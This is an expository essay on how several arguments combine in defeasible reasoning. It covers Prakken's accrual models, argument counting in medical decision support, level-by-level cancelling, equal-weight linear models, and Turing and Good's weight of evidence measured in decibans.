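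Nair gives an extreme example, in which two reasons to believe a claim together disprove it. Two men dislike each other and are rarely at the same party. Learning that either man will come to a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will, but learning that both will come proves this false. Suppose that each man has a 10 per cent chance of coming and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that both do. Learning that one man is coming raises the probability that exactly one comes from about 20 per cent to 99 per cent. Learning that the other is coming too lowers it to zero.

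The next principle is that combined reasons replace the individual ones in the comparison. Suppose a runner has not run for two days, and for him this outweighs heat and rain together but would not outweigh rain alone. If it is hot and raining, he should run. He can't stay at home because of the rain and ignore the heat, since the comparison should use all the available information. The 1996 version of Reason-Based Logic breaks this principle by allowing a conclusion to follow when only some of the reasons for it outweigh all the reasons against it, on the assumption that further reasons for it could only help. For this runner, it would follow both that he should run and that he should not.

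Modgil and Bench-Capon (2010), in *Integrating Dialectical and Accrual Modes of Argumentation*, object to how Prakken states the principle. Prakken holds that heat and rain become inapplicable as separate arguments once they combine. Modgil and Bench-Capon reply that both remain good reasons not to run. They argue that the ranking of each single reason against the opposing one stops applying, because a ranking of the whole set takes precedence. The two accounts usually agree on whether to run, but they differ on whether the arguments accepted at the end are heat and rain or one "super-argument" made from both.

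Prakken's remaining principle is to remove flawed arguments before combining the rest. The runner may have inferred that it was raining from a wet window, when his mother's cooking had steamed it up. Or a witness may turn out to be unreliable, so that his statement is no reason to believe what he says. Prakken derives from this a two-stage procedure, which tests each argument separately, then combines those that pass and compares them with the joint case on the other side. Undercutting defeaters apply in the first stage, and rebutting defeaters for the claim itself apply in the second.

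Nair points out a pattern that fits this division. An argument can rebut each of two arguments without rebutting their combination, as John's clean record does, but no argument seems to undercut each of two arguments without also undercutting their combination.

### A rule for every combination

There are two main ways to build accrual into a formal model. The knowledge representation approach is to write a separate rule for every combination of reasons. For a jogger who likes hot, rainy weather, the rules might be:

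- If it is raining and not hot, don't run.
- If it is hot and not raining, don't run.
- If it is hot and raining, run.

Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of statements depend on each other, work the same way. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth values of the statements it directly depends on.

The inference approach needs only one rule for each kind of reason. A reasoner first builds the separate arguments, then uses a general inference step to combine those that share a conclusion.

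Writing a rule for every combination quickly becomes laborious. A set of n reasons has 2^n − 1 combinations, so there are 15 for four reasons and 8,191 for the thirteen witnesses who said the *Titanic* broke apart. Prakken does not think this is a serious objection, because a computer can generate the rules. Besides, someone has to determine the strength of each combination in both approaches.

His main objection concerns unreliable witnesses. Suppose Andy and Bob testify to the same thing, and a program has these rules:

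1. If a witness testifies to something, presume that it is true.
2. If two different witnesses testify to something, presume that it is true.
3. If two different witnesses testify to the same thing, rule 1 does not apply to either of them.
4. If a witness is unreliable, rule 1 does not apply to that witness.

Rule 3 is meant to replace the individual arguments with the joint one. If Bob turns out to be unreliable, rule 4 blocks rule 1 for him, but this changes nothing because rule 3 has already blocked it. Rule 2 still applies because two witnesses testified, so Bob's worthless statement continues to strengthen Andy's.

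The obvious fix is to add a rule that blocks rule 2 when either witness is unreliable. But then Andy's testimony has no effect, because rule 3 still prevents it from counting alone, so rule 3 needs an exception too. With more witnesses, the rules for every group that includes Bob need similar changes. The steamed-up window example avoids this problem because a rule that requires rain doesn't apply when it isn't raining. Bob's case is harder because it is still true that he testified.

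A computer could presumably also generate these repairs, so the case does not prove that the approach is unworkable. Prakken objects that the approach misrepresents how people argue. They discuss whether Bob is reliable and leave him out if he is not, rather than discussing the quality of each group of witnesses he belongs to.

The inference approach has the opposite drawback, because it combines arguments that should stay separate unless someone blocks the combination. For example, "she testified to it" and "she testified to it and has been reliable before" are both reasons to believe a witness, but they rest on the same statement, which should not count twice. Some legal rules should also be kept separate from the reasons behind them. Lawmakers often adopt a rule after weighing the reasons on both sides, so a judge who weighed the rule together with those reasons would be repeating their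 work.

### Combining as a step of inference

The inference approach also raises a logical puzzle. Suppose the argument from John's clean record (C) defeats both the argument from his robbery (A) and the argument from the injury (B) when each is considered alone. If A and B are parts of the joint case A+B, then C defeats parts of A+B. An argument normally fails when any part of it fails, so C defeats A+B as well. A joint case could then never win against an argument that defeats its members individually.

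Prakken solved this in 2005 by labelling each conclusion with the premises behind it. In effect, Andy's testimony supports "true on Andy's word" and Bob's supports "true on Bob's word". A witness who denies the claim contradicts neither, so her testimony cannot rebut them. Only an undercutting defeater or an attack on a premise can defeat them. An accrual rule then derives the plain claim from any set of labelled conclusions, and the arguments for and against the claim conflict only at this step. Another rule prevents any smaller set from accruing when a larger one does.

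If Bob is unreliable, the step to "true on Bob's word" fails. The accrual of both testimonies then fails too, as does the ban on using Andy's testimony alone, because that ban depended on both testimonies. Andy's testimony can then be used alone, without a special rule for pairs that include Bob.

In another of Prakken's examples, the witnesses Andy, Bob, Carl and Derek assert something that Emily and Fanny deny. It then emerges that Andy and Derek conferred and that Fanny has lied as a witness before, so their testimony is excluded, leaving Bob and Carl against Emily. The logic does not determine whether two witnesses defeat one. If Emily's testimony is stronger than Bob's and Carl's combined, the claim fails, and neither Bob's nor Carl's testimony can be used against hers on its own.

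In a variation, Bob and Carl independently confirm what Andy and Derek said. The conferring is then no longer a reason to disregard Andy and Derek, so all four testimonies combine against Emily's. But the conferring may still make the joint case weaker than if all four had spoken independently.

### The 2019 revision

Prakken replaced this construction in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019). ASPIC+ is a general framework for building arguments from premises and rules and working out which survive attack. Prakken had come to think that the old model's labels were unnatural. The model could also require an argument for every subset of a group, so it grew as fast as a list of rules for every combination. It also gave the wrong result for some arguments whose last step is deductive.

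Prakken illustrates this last fault with two witnesses. Albert says he saw a suspect in the Vondelpark, in Amsterdam, at 9.00 one morning. Bill says he saw the suspect at the city's Central Station at 10.30. Each statement implies that the suspect was in Amsterdam that morning. In 2005 Prakken held that deductive steps never accrue, because one valid deduction is enough, and he dismissed the intuition that the two witnesses support each other. He reversed this view in 2019 because the deductions, though certain, rest on uncertain testimony. The arguments therefore do accrue, and a reasoner must weigh them together against a third witness, Cathy, who says the suspect was not in Amsterdam. This correction matters in practice because witnesses seldom report exactly the same observation.

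The new model adapts ideas from a system by Thomas Gordon. It has no labels and no combined arguments. Instead, it collects the arguments for each conclusion in an "accrual set" and uses a preference relation to compare whole sets, which brings it close to Modgil and Bench-Capon's view. Every argument starts as undecided, and the calculation proceeds in rounds:

- An argument must enter the set for its conclusion if all its undercutting defeaters have failed and the arguments for its premises stand.
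- It must stay out if an undercutting defeater stands or an argument for one of its premises has failed.
- In any other case it may be in or out, and the comparison has to allow for both.

The rounds stop when nothing changes.

Prakken applies this to a Dutch bill that would have imposed minimum sentences on people who repeat serious crimes. Its supporters argue that it would reduce crime, answer the public's call for harsher sentences and underline norms. Its opponents argue that it would harden relations between judges and the legislature and force judges to be severe in less serious cases. They also deny that it would reduce crime and that answering the public's call is good.

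If both denials succeed, one argument for the bill faces two against it. Prakken ranks the sets by size here, purely for illustration, so the arguments against the bill win. But if the dispute about the public's call ends in a tie, there may be either one or two arguments for the bill. Two would equal the number against it, so a cautious reasoner reaches no conclusion about the bill.

The model needs only five arguments about the merits of the bill, whereas a separate argument for every combination would make ten. The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because while arguments remain undecided, the comparison has to cover every set they could form. Prakken leaves the design of a computational procedure to future work.

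### Where the strength of a joint case comes from

None of these models determines how strong several arguments are together. Prakken's preference relation can rank sets of defeasible arguments in any way, including one that makes every set exactly as strong as its strongest member, as Pollock's rule does. So someone can accept the models and still agree with Pollock about any particular set of arguments.

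Prakken mentions one default that would narrow the choice. If one set of reasons outweighs another, we presume that it still does after it gains a reason or the other side loses one. This captures Verheij's idea that arguments normally reinforce each other, and exceptions such as heat and rain can override it. But the default applies only when we already know that one set outweighs another. John's clean record outweighs each crime singly, but the default doesn't settle whether it outweighs the two crimes together.

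This gap may be acceptable in law, because judges are supposed to decide how much two crimes weigh against a clean record. It is more troubling for questions of fact, because whether two agreeing witnesses are more likely to be right than one opposing witness does not depend on anyone's decision, and a reasoner can get it wrong.

Nair finds it incredible that no general principle connects the combined strength of several reasons with their individual strengths. In his main example, a cinema and a restaurant lie across a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor the meal is worth the toll alone, but both together are. If the toll is a reason of strength 25 against crossing, and the film and the meal are reasons of strength 20 and 15 for crossing, addition explains the result, because the reasons for crossing total 35. However, addition fails in the examples of heat and rain and of the two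 party guests.

Nair therefore proposes that the strengths of reasons add only when the reasons are not derivative. A reason is derivative if it owes its force to some other reason. News that one guest is coming supports "exactly one will come" only because it supports "he will come and the other won't", so it is derivative. But the film and the meal are derivative too, since they are reasons to cross the bridge only because crossing is a way to get to them. Nair admits this and suggests, as a first repair, that reasons for two different acts add if a person can do both. If the only showing of the film clashed with the only sitting at the restaurant, having both across the bridge would be no better reason to pay the toll than having one.

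Addition has other critics. Keeling (2021) argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that an additive model can handle cases where either of two factors is enough to require an action, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds of case. Nair (2021) looks to probability in *“Adding Up” Reasons* for a better account of how strengths combine.

### The four weak arguments as a joint case

The running example has no undercutting defeaters, so all four weak arguments pass the first stage and combine. Each loses alone, by 0.3 to 0.8, but these scores are consistent with the combined case either winning, as the arguments from John's two crimes do, or losing. Prakken's default doesn't settle the question, because it extends an existing win and the claim's side has none.

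Nothing in the example establishes that these arguments are of a kind whose scores can be added. Adding them would give the claim 1.2, which is above the top of the scale, against 0.8 for the other side. Even three of the weak arguments would then outweigh the other side, with a total of 0.9.

The four weak arguments can form 15 combinations, counting each argument alone, and the scores determine only how each single argument fares against the strong one. Someone would have to decide the other 11 cases to be ready for any undercutting defeater. If the four arguments are interchangeable, three decisions are enough: one for any pair, one for any three and one for all four. Suppose a judge decides that all four together defeat the strong argument but that no three of them do. An undercutting defeater for one weak argument would then reverse the verdict on the claim, even though it is no evidence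 that the claim is false. Under Pollock's rule, the same defeater would leave the verdict unchanged.

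## Counting arguments for and against

Unlike a judge, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses cannot simply decide how much each argument weighs, and often has no figures to go by. One option is then to count the arguments on each side.

Benjamin Franklin described a method close to this in September 1772, in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was wondering whether to accept a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin said he could not advise Priestley what to decide, but could tell him how. He himself would draw a line down a sheet of paper, head the columns "Pro" and "Con", and write down reasons as they occurred to him over three or four days. Then he compared them. If a reason on one side seemed equal to a reason on the other, he struck out both. If one reason for the plan seemed equal to two against it, he struck out all three. He judged the balance from the reasons that remained,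 and if nothing important occurred to him in another day or two, he acted on it.

Franklin's method requires no numbers, but the person using it has to judge which reasons, or small groups of reasons, are equal. Counting arguments amounts to using the method while treating every reason as equal, so that reasons on opposite sides cancel in pairs and the longer list wins.

### A logic that counts

John Fox and Paul Krause developed a formal version at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, where they worked on software to help doctors make decisions. In *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (1992), they explain why they wanted an alternative to probabilities. Medical reference books usually call a symptom "typical" or "common" without giving a frequency. Some of the diseases are rare, so collecting frequencies can take years, and figures from one clinic may not hold in another.

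Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, set out the logic. An argument consists of a sentence, which is the claim at issue, the grounds, which are the facts and rules behind the argument, and a sign, which is one of these:

- \+ means that the argument supports the claim.
- ++ means that it establishes the claim conclusively.
- − means that it opposes the claim.
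- −− means that it conclusively rules the claim out.

By the weakest link principle, an argument has the sign + if any of its steps does. The aggregation rule then gives ++ if any argument for the claim has the sign ++, and otherwise gives the number of arguments for the claim.

Their example is about tumour cells, which keep growing when normal cells would stop. A small database contains four items:

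1. Cells are growth-limited (+).
2. Tumour cells are cells (++).
3. Tumour cells are not growth-limited (++).
4. This cell is a tumour cell (++).

Items 4, 2 and 1 form an argument that this cell is growth-limited. Item 1 has only a +, so the argument also has a +, and the rule returns a count of 1. Items 4 and 3 form an argument that the cell is not growth-limited. Both items have a ++, so the rule returns ++. The second result prevails because a conclusive argument outranks any number of arguments like the first.

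The rule returns 1 for "growth-limited" even though the database proves the opposite, because it counts arguments on only one side at a time. A user has to apply it to both the claim and its denial and compare the results. Fox and colleagues also describe a stricter version that excludes defeated arguments before counting, which removes the argument for limited growth.

### Why each argument gets one vote

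Counting assumes that all the arguments with a + are equally strong. Fox and Parsons, in *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, consider this reasonable when nobody knows how the strengths compare, though the count agrees with probability theory only under particular conditions. Fox (2003), in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief*, bases the assumption on the principle of insufficient reason, which allows someone with no reason to favor one hypothesis over another to be equally confident in both. Fox extends the principle from hypotheses to arguments. If one diagnosis has three arguments for it, another has two and another has one, the doctor should rank them in that order.

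This defence works only for someone who knows nothing about the relative strengths of the arguments. A historian who thinks Lightoller's training made him a better observer already has a reason to give him more than one vote. Counting also assumes that an extra supporting argument never weakens a case. This is false in Nair's example of the two party guests, where each guest's attendance supports a claim that is disproved if both attend.

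Fox and Krause illustrate their approach with a young patient, Fred Smith, who has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. These symptoms could come from gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer. His youth is an argument against both, and his normal appetite is another argument against cancer. If each symptom counts as one argument for each disease, cancer has two arguments for it and two against, while an ulcer has two for and one against. One scoring rule Fox and Krause suggest is the proportion of arguments in favour, which is 1/2 for cancer and 2/3 for an ulcer. An endoscopy then finds nothing wrong, and they treat this as decisive regardless of the count.

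Fred's youth is an argument against these diseases because they are rarer in young people, but it counts as only one argument however rare they are. It counts equally against a disease that affects one young person in a million and a disease that affects one in fifty. Some such facts could have the sign −−, but that would rule the disease out, which is also wrong because a very rare disease is still possible.

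The counts can also be compared by ratio or by surplus, and the assumption that all arguments are equal doesn't determine which to use. A drug with two arguments for it and one against has a better ratio than a drug with five for it and three against, but a smaller surplus. Striking out pairs, as Franklin did, measures the surplus, whereas Fox and Krause's proportion ranks options by the ratio.

### Importance without numbers

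People who cannot put a number on an argument's importance can often still say that it matters far more than another. The sign ++ allows for one such distinction. Dubois and colleagues allow as many levels of importance as the user wants, provided that each level is far more important than the one below it. Arguments at the same level count equally.

They state their preferred rule for a choice between two options, such as Luc's holidays. For a single claim, it becomes the following procedure:

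1. Start with the most important level that contains any arguments.
2. Cancel arguments for the claim against arguments against it, one for one.
3. If any arguments are left at this level, the side they belong to wins.
4. If none are left, go down to the next level and repeat.

The claim therefore wins if, at the highest level where the two sides have different numbers of arguments, its own side has more.

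The advantage over looking only at the strongest arguments is clearest when those arguments are equally strong. Dubois and colleagues imagine Luka, who is choosing between two gyms. Both are very expensive. One is also badly located, which matters moderately to him, and has a squash court, which he might never use. If he considers only the strongest point, which is price, he has no reason to prefer either gym. If he cancels the price, the bad location is the most important point left, so he chooses the other gym.

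The procedure never reverses a clear win for the strongest argument. It only breaks ties, and Dubois and colleagues prove that no other rule can break them in a way that meets all of these conditions:

- It ranks any two options, and the rankings never go round in a circle.
- It ignores arguments that apply equally to both options.
- It leaves the ranking of single arguments as it was.

If all the arguments are on the same level of importance, the method amounts to plain counting. If each argument is on its own level, the most important one determines the outcome.

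Suppose Jones says that it is raining and Smith, whom the listener trusts equally, says that it is not. There is also a faint sound that might be rain. Pollock's subtraction still leaves neither belief justified, because the sound is weaker than Smith's word. Under the level-by-level rule, by contrast, the two reports cancel, and the sound is left as a reason to believe that it is raining. This is sensible if the reports are exactly equal. But arguments on the same level may be only roughly equal, and a small difference in strength between the reports could easily matter more than the sound.

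Dubois and colleagues show that addition can reproduce the rule if the weights rise steeply enough. With five arguments on two levels, it is enough for a strong argument to weigh five times as much as a weak one. With 41 arguments, the same method makes it weigh 41 times as much. No fixed ratio works for every number of arguments, because enough weak arguments would outweigh the strong one. The rule is therefore suitable only if no number of weak arguments could equal a strong one, which a user who says only "this matters much more" may not mean.

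### Two verdicts on the standing example

Plain counting accepts the claim in the standing example by four arguments to one. Fox and colleagues' rule also accepts it, because an argument with a score of 0.8 is strong but not conclusive. The level-by-level rule rejects the claim because the only argument on the top level is against it. The procedure stops at that level without considering the four weak arguments, and would do so however many there were.

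The scores favour the level-by-level verdict in one respect, because Fox's case for equal votes depends on having no information about strength, and in this example that information is available. But scores don't settle where one level ends and the next begins, so a small difference in strength can reverse the verdict. Suppose three arguments for a claim each score 0.75 and one against it scores 0.8. The claim wins by three to one if all four arguments belong to the same level, but loses if the one scoring 0.8 belongs to a higher level.

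### Tests of equal and approximate weights

The classic evidence for equal weights concerns predictions from several measurements. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, and statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) reviewed models in which all the weights are equal. The modeller still has to choose the measurements, decide whether a high value of each is a good or a bad sign, and put them on a common scale.

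One of his data sets covered 90 graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois, with ten measurements for each, including test scores and ratings by other students. Eighty people predicted the students' grades from these measurements, and their predictions correlated .33 on average with the actual grades. An equal-weight model reached .60. A model with fitted weights reached .57 on students whose grades were not used to fit it. With so few students, the fitted weights partly reflected chance, a problem equal weights avoid because they are not fitted to the data.

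Equal weights did worse on another of Dawes's data sets, where the task was to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients using a personality test. They reached .34, against .46 for fitted weights. This set contained 861 patients, so there was much more data for estimating the weights. Equal weights are a good choice when data are scarce, which is also when Fox recommends counting.

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, ran a broader test on 20 data sets, comparing equal weights with fitted weights and with a method called Take the Best. Each method learned from half of the cases, then predicted which of two things in the other half scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Take the Best goes through the clues from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first that favours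 one side. Dubois and colleagues point out that their level-by-level rule is the same as Take the Best when every clue has its own level.

| Method | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% |
| Fitted weights | 77% | 68% |
| Take the Best | 75% | 71% |

The three methods were almost equally accurate on new cases. This is good evidence that equal weights can be accurate enough, but it gives little reason to prefer counting to deciding by the best clue. Averages over many predictions are also weak evidence about a case like the standing example, where the two methods disagree.

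The medical evidence is similar, although some of the studies that supporters of counting cite did not test counting. The closest is a 1990 study by O'Neil and Glowinski, which Fox and Krause summarise. Its unweighted rule for diagnosing heart attacks could not be distinguished in performance from a precise probability calculation. Fox and Krause also cite a 1980 comparison of two programs on patients with one of five stomach and bowel conditions. A program with simple rules, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then perhaps cancer", was right about 70 per cent of the time, much like a program that used the exact frequency of each symptom in each disease. But the simple rules referred to combinations of symptoms, so they already reflected some knowledge of what matters.

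Chard (1991), in *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*, compared diagnoses made with exact probabilities to diagnoses made with only two or three categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely". He simulated the symptoms of a case of pelvic infection on a computer and used Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to reach each diagnosis. The categories did almost as well as the exact figures for conditions with a prior probability of at least 20 per cent. But conditions with a probability of 3 per cent or less disappeared from the diagnosis completely, which a doctor could not accept if one of them was dangerous.

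A later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), found the opposite weakness when it compared two programs for diagnosing a car that will not start. One program used ordinary probabilities, and the other kept only their orders of magnitude. The approximate program identified the true fault as well as the numerical one, but did significantly worse when faults had a prior probability above 3 per cent. Approximate figures can evidently be good enough, but the range in which they work depends on the scheme. Both experiments still used a formula to combine probabilities, so neither is evidence that a doctor or mechanic could simply count the clues.

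Fox reviews three medical programs that used arguments in practice. CAPSULE, which advises family doctors on prescriptions, considers nine factors, including side effects, interactions with other drugs and cost. It ranks the drugs by the ratio of arguments for to arguments against. In a controlled study, doctors who used it agreed with experts 70 per cent more often, and missed a cheaper, equally effective drug half as often. CADMIUM, which also gives arguments equal weights, helps radiographers decide whether abnormalities in breast X-rays are malignant, and it clearly improved their performance. But CAPSULE also drew doctors' attention to drugs and prices they might have overlooked, and CADMIUM also analysed the images. The results that Fox reports don't separate these benefits from the effect of equal weights.

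The third program, RAGs, estimates whether a woman's family history puts her at high, moderate or ordinary risk of carrying a gene for breast cancer. It gives each risk factor a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and adds them up. For 50 families, its classifications all matched those of the leading statistical software. This is impressive, but it supports approximate weights rather than equal ones, and the two programs had to agree only on the category. *Towards a general model for argumentation services* reports that 93 per cent of primary care practitioners preferred RAGs' list of arguments to the presentation in a conventional statistical program.

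### One argument or three

The main objection to counting arguments is that the total depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose a survivor of the *Titanic* says that she saw the hull split, heard metal tear and watched the stern settle back on the water. A historian could count her testimony as one argument that the ship broke or as three.

The formal logic has the same problem. Suppose we add to the tumour-cell database that this cell is human and that human cells are growth-limited (+). There are now two arguments that the cell is growth-limited, although the new rule only restates part of the old one. The logic treats the arguments as separate because their grounds differ. Fox and Parsons acknowledge that their counting rule ignores the grounds, and they think it can ignore interactions between arguments because the signs are so coarse. But coarse signs make the problem worse,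 because a counting rule has to count the repeated argument fully or not at all, whereas a rule with finer weights could give it a small extra weight.

Keynes had found a similar fault in the principle of insufficient reason. Suppose we know nothing about a man's country or about the size of any country. The principle makes him as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France, so he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But if we treat the British Isles as a single possibility, he is only as likely to come from there as from France. Keynes therefore restricted the principle to possibilities that cannot be divided into further possibilities of the same kind, a condition that arguments seldom meet.

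Cancelling level by level doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that the strong argument in the standing example rests on several observations, each of which would be a weak argument if listed separately:

| How the case against the claim is listed | Plain counting | Level by level |
|---|---|---|
| One strong argument | Claim wins, 4 to 1 | Claim loses, 0 to 1 on the top level |
| Three weak arguments | Claim wins, 4 to 3 | Claim wins, 4 to 3 |
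| Five weak arguments | Claim loses, 4 to 5 | Claim loses, 4 to 5 |

Dividing the strong argument always helps its side under plain counting, but under the level-by-level rule, dividing it into three makes its side lose, because the pieces fall to the lower level, where the other side has more arguments. An advocate who knew which rule a jury was using could divide arguments or leave them whole to suit it.

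The best reply is that counting is meant only for independent arguments, as Fox specifies, so we must first decide which arguments are independent. One test is whether they could fail separately. If the survivor invented her story, all three of her observations are worthless, so they should count as one argument. Reports from two survivors who never met should count as two, because discrediting one does not discredit the other. This test requires some knowledge of where the arguments come from, but much less than giving each one a weight would.

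The test doesn't always give a clear answer. If the survivor was honest but had poor eyesight, we should discount what she saw but not what she heard, and her testimony begins to look like two arguments. Two witnesses who talked briefly before they testified provide more evidence than one witness but less than two independent witnesses, so counting them as either one argument or two is inaccurate.

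A fixed list of factors offers some further protection. CAPSULE considers the same nine factors for every drug, so nobody can add arguments just to help a favourite. The list could still be poor. If its designers had divided cost into the price of a packet and the price of a course of treatment, every cheap drug would have gained a vote. But doctors prescribe for the same conditions repeatedly, so the designers can try different lists and keep the one that leads to the best decisions. A historian counting arguments about a single shipwreck cannot test lists this way.

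## Adding up weights by probability

A survivor's testimony can count as one argument or as three, so counting arguments can give different totals for the same evidence. A method that follows from Bayes' theorem keeps the total the same by weighting each piece of evidence by how much it changes the odds of the claim. Evidence for the claim has a positive weight, evidence against it has a negative one, and the verdict depends on the sum.

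### From odds to weights

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' theorem gives one equation for the claim and one for its denial:

- P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)
- P(not H|E) = P(not H) × P(E|not H) / P(E)

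Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before the evidence × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio.

The mathematician Alan Turing (2015) explains the formula with invented figures in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that Britain long kept secret. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of these men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. Out of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 die of something else, 12 of them in bed. If we know only that a man died in bed, the odds that he died of heart failure are 8 to 12, or 2 to 3. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the initial odds of 1/4 by the likelihood ratio of 8/3 gives 2/3.

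Turing then adds two more facts, that the man's father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. He assumes that the three facts are conditionally independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. This allows him to multiply the three likelihood ratios. With many pieces of evidence it is easier to add logarithms, so he defines a unit called the deciban:

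weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

| Evidence | Probability if he died of heart failure | Probability if he did not | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 2/15 | 1/480 | 64 | 18.1 |

Adding the initial odds of 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, brings the total to 12.1 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good summarizes the method as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

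Percentage points would not work in place of logarithms. Good objects that a measure based on the rise in probability treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 as equal to a rise from 3/4 to certainty. An equal rise from 0.9 would give a probability of 1.15, which is impossible.

The weights of two connected pieces of evidence also add up to their combined weight, as long as the second gets only the weight it has for someone who already knows the first. Once a historian knows that a survivor saw the *Titanic*'s hull split, the survivor's statement that she also heard metal tear may add very little. If the historian adjusts the weights this way, the total is the same whether the testimony counts as one argument or several.

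### The ban

Turing needed the unit for his work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good (1979), who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, describes the period in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. The codebreakers entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing called a factor of ten a "ban". He named a tenth of a ban the "deciban", by analogy with the decibel.

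The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already used the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in 1878 and called it weight of evidence, though Good reports that Turing did not know this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* points out that statistics journals had also published articles promoting such ratios before Turing used them.

One of Turing's worked problems sets weak evidence against strong evidence. In a Vigenère cipher, a repeated keyword determines how far each letter of the message moves along the alphabet. A codebreaker who knows the keyword's length can collect all the letters shifted by the same key letter, then try each possible key letter. In Turing's example, trying the key letter B turns nine cipher letters into C, Q, W, S, S, S, O, A and V.

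S is common in English, so each S is about twice as probable if B is the right key letter as if it is wrong. Q is rare, so it is 20 times less probable if B is right. Turing scores the letters in half-decibans. The three Ss add 17, the single Q subtracts 26, and the other five letters subtract 8. The total is −17 half-decibans, or 8.5 decibans against B. Turing admits that the letters are not quite independent of each other but considers it a useful approximation to treat them as if they were.

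It helps to know a few values by heart. This table adds, for each weight, the probability of a claim that started at even odds:

| Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans, rounded | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 7 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 13 | 95% |

### The four weak arguments and the strong one

In the standing example, each weak argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is about 3 decibans for the claim. The strong argument has a ratio of 1/10, which is 10 decibans against it. If all five are conditionally independent, the sum is

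4 × 3.01 − 10 = 2.04 decibans

Multiplying the ratios gives the same result, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/10 = 1.6. A claim that started at even odds now has odds of 1.6 to 1 in its favour, or a probability of 62 per cent. Under Pollock's rule, the same likelihood ratios gave odds of 5 to 1 against the claim, because only one of the four weak arguments counted.

The claim wins narrowly. With three weak arguments its probability would be 44 per cent, and with five it would be 76 per cent. If an undercutting defeater destroyed one of the four, that argument's likelihood ratio would become 1 and its weight zero, so the claim would lose. Connections between the four arguments could also change the total a great deal.

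Small errors in the weights matter just as much. If each weak argument were worth 2.5 decibans instead of 3 (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 2), the two sides would balance exactly. According to Good, a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive, so the verdict here depends on differences that a careful person could barely notice.

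The result also depends on how probable the claim was to begin with. Evidence worth 2 decibans makes a claim more probable than not only if its initial probability was above about 38 per cent. A claim that starts at 20 per cent ends at 29 per cent. The rules that count arguments or compare the strongest ones have no separate place for a starting probability, so someone using them would have to enter it as a further argument.

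Weight measures how much evidence changes the odds of a claim, so a claim with positive weight behind it can still be improbable. In the discussion printed with Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld thought this made the measure useless for deciding what to believe. Suppose two trials each have a 50 per cent chance of success, but the chance that both succeed is only 5 per cent. If the first trial succeeds, this is evidence for "both succeed", which rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and evidence against "the second succeeds", which falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Yet after the first success the two claims are equivalent, so the same evidence seems to count both for and against the same belief.

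Good replied that the claims were not equivalent before the news arrived, and that they end with the same odds, 1 to 9, as they should. This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also means that nobody can decide what to believe from the weight of the latest evidence alone.

### When counting gives the same answer

Suppose there are n arguments for a claim and m against it, all conditionally independent and of the same weight w. The total is (n − m) × w, which is positive whenever n is larger than m. If the claim starts at even odds, counting the arguments on each side therefore gives the right verdict.

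The formula also implies that the two sides should be compared by surplus rather than by ratio. If each argument for the claim has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each argument against it has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, two arguments to one give odds of 2 to 1, while five to three give odds of 4 to 1, even though a smaller proportion of them favour the claim.

When arguments have unequal weights, the side with fewer arguments can have more total weight. Good considers a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number has a likelihood ratio of 4/5, which subtracts about 1 deciban. Suppose that 24 throws produce 8 sixes. If each throw counts as one argument, there are 16 arguments that the die is fair and 8 that it is loaded. But adding the weights gives 8.6 decibans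 for loading, or odds of about 7 to 1 if both possibilities were equally probable at first.

In the standing example, counting arguments and adding their weights both favour the claim, but counting exaggerates its lead. A count cancels the strong argument against the claim with just one weak argument for it, leaving three weak arguments unopposed. Those three would be worth 9 decibans, or a probability of 89 per cent. The strong argument has enough weight to cancel slightly more than three weak ones.

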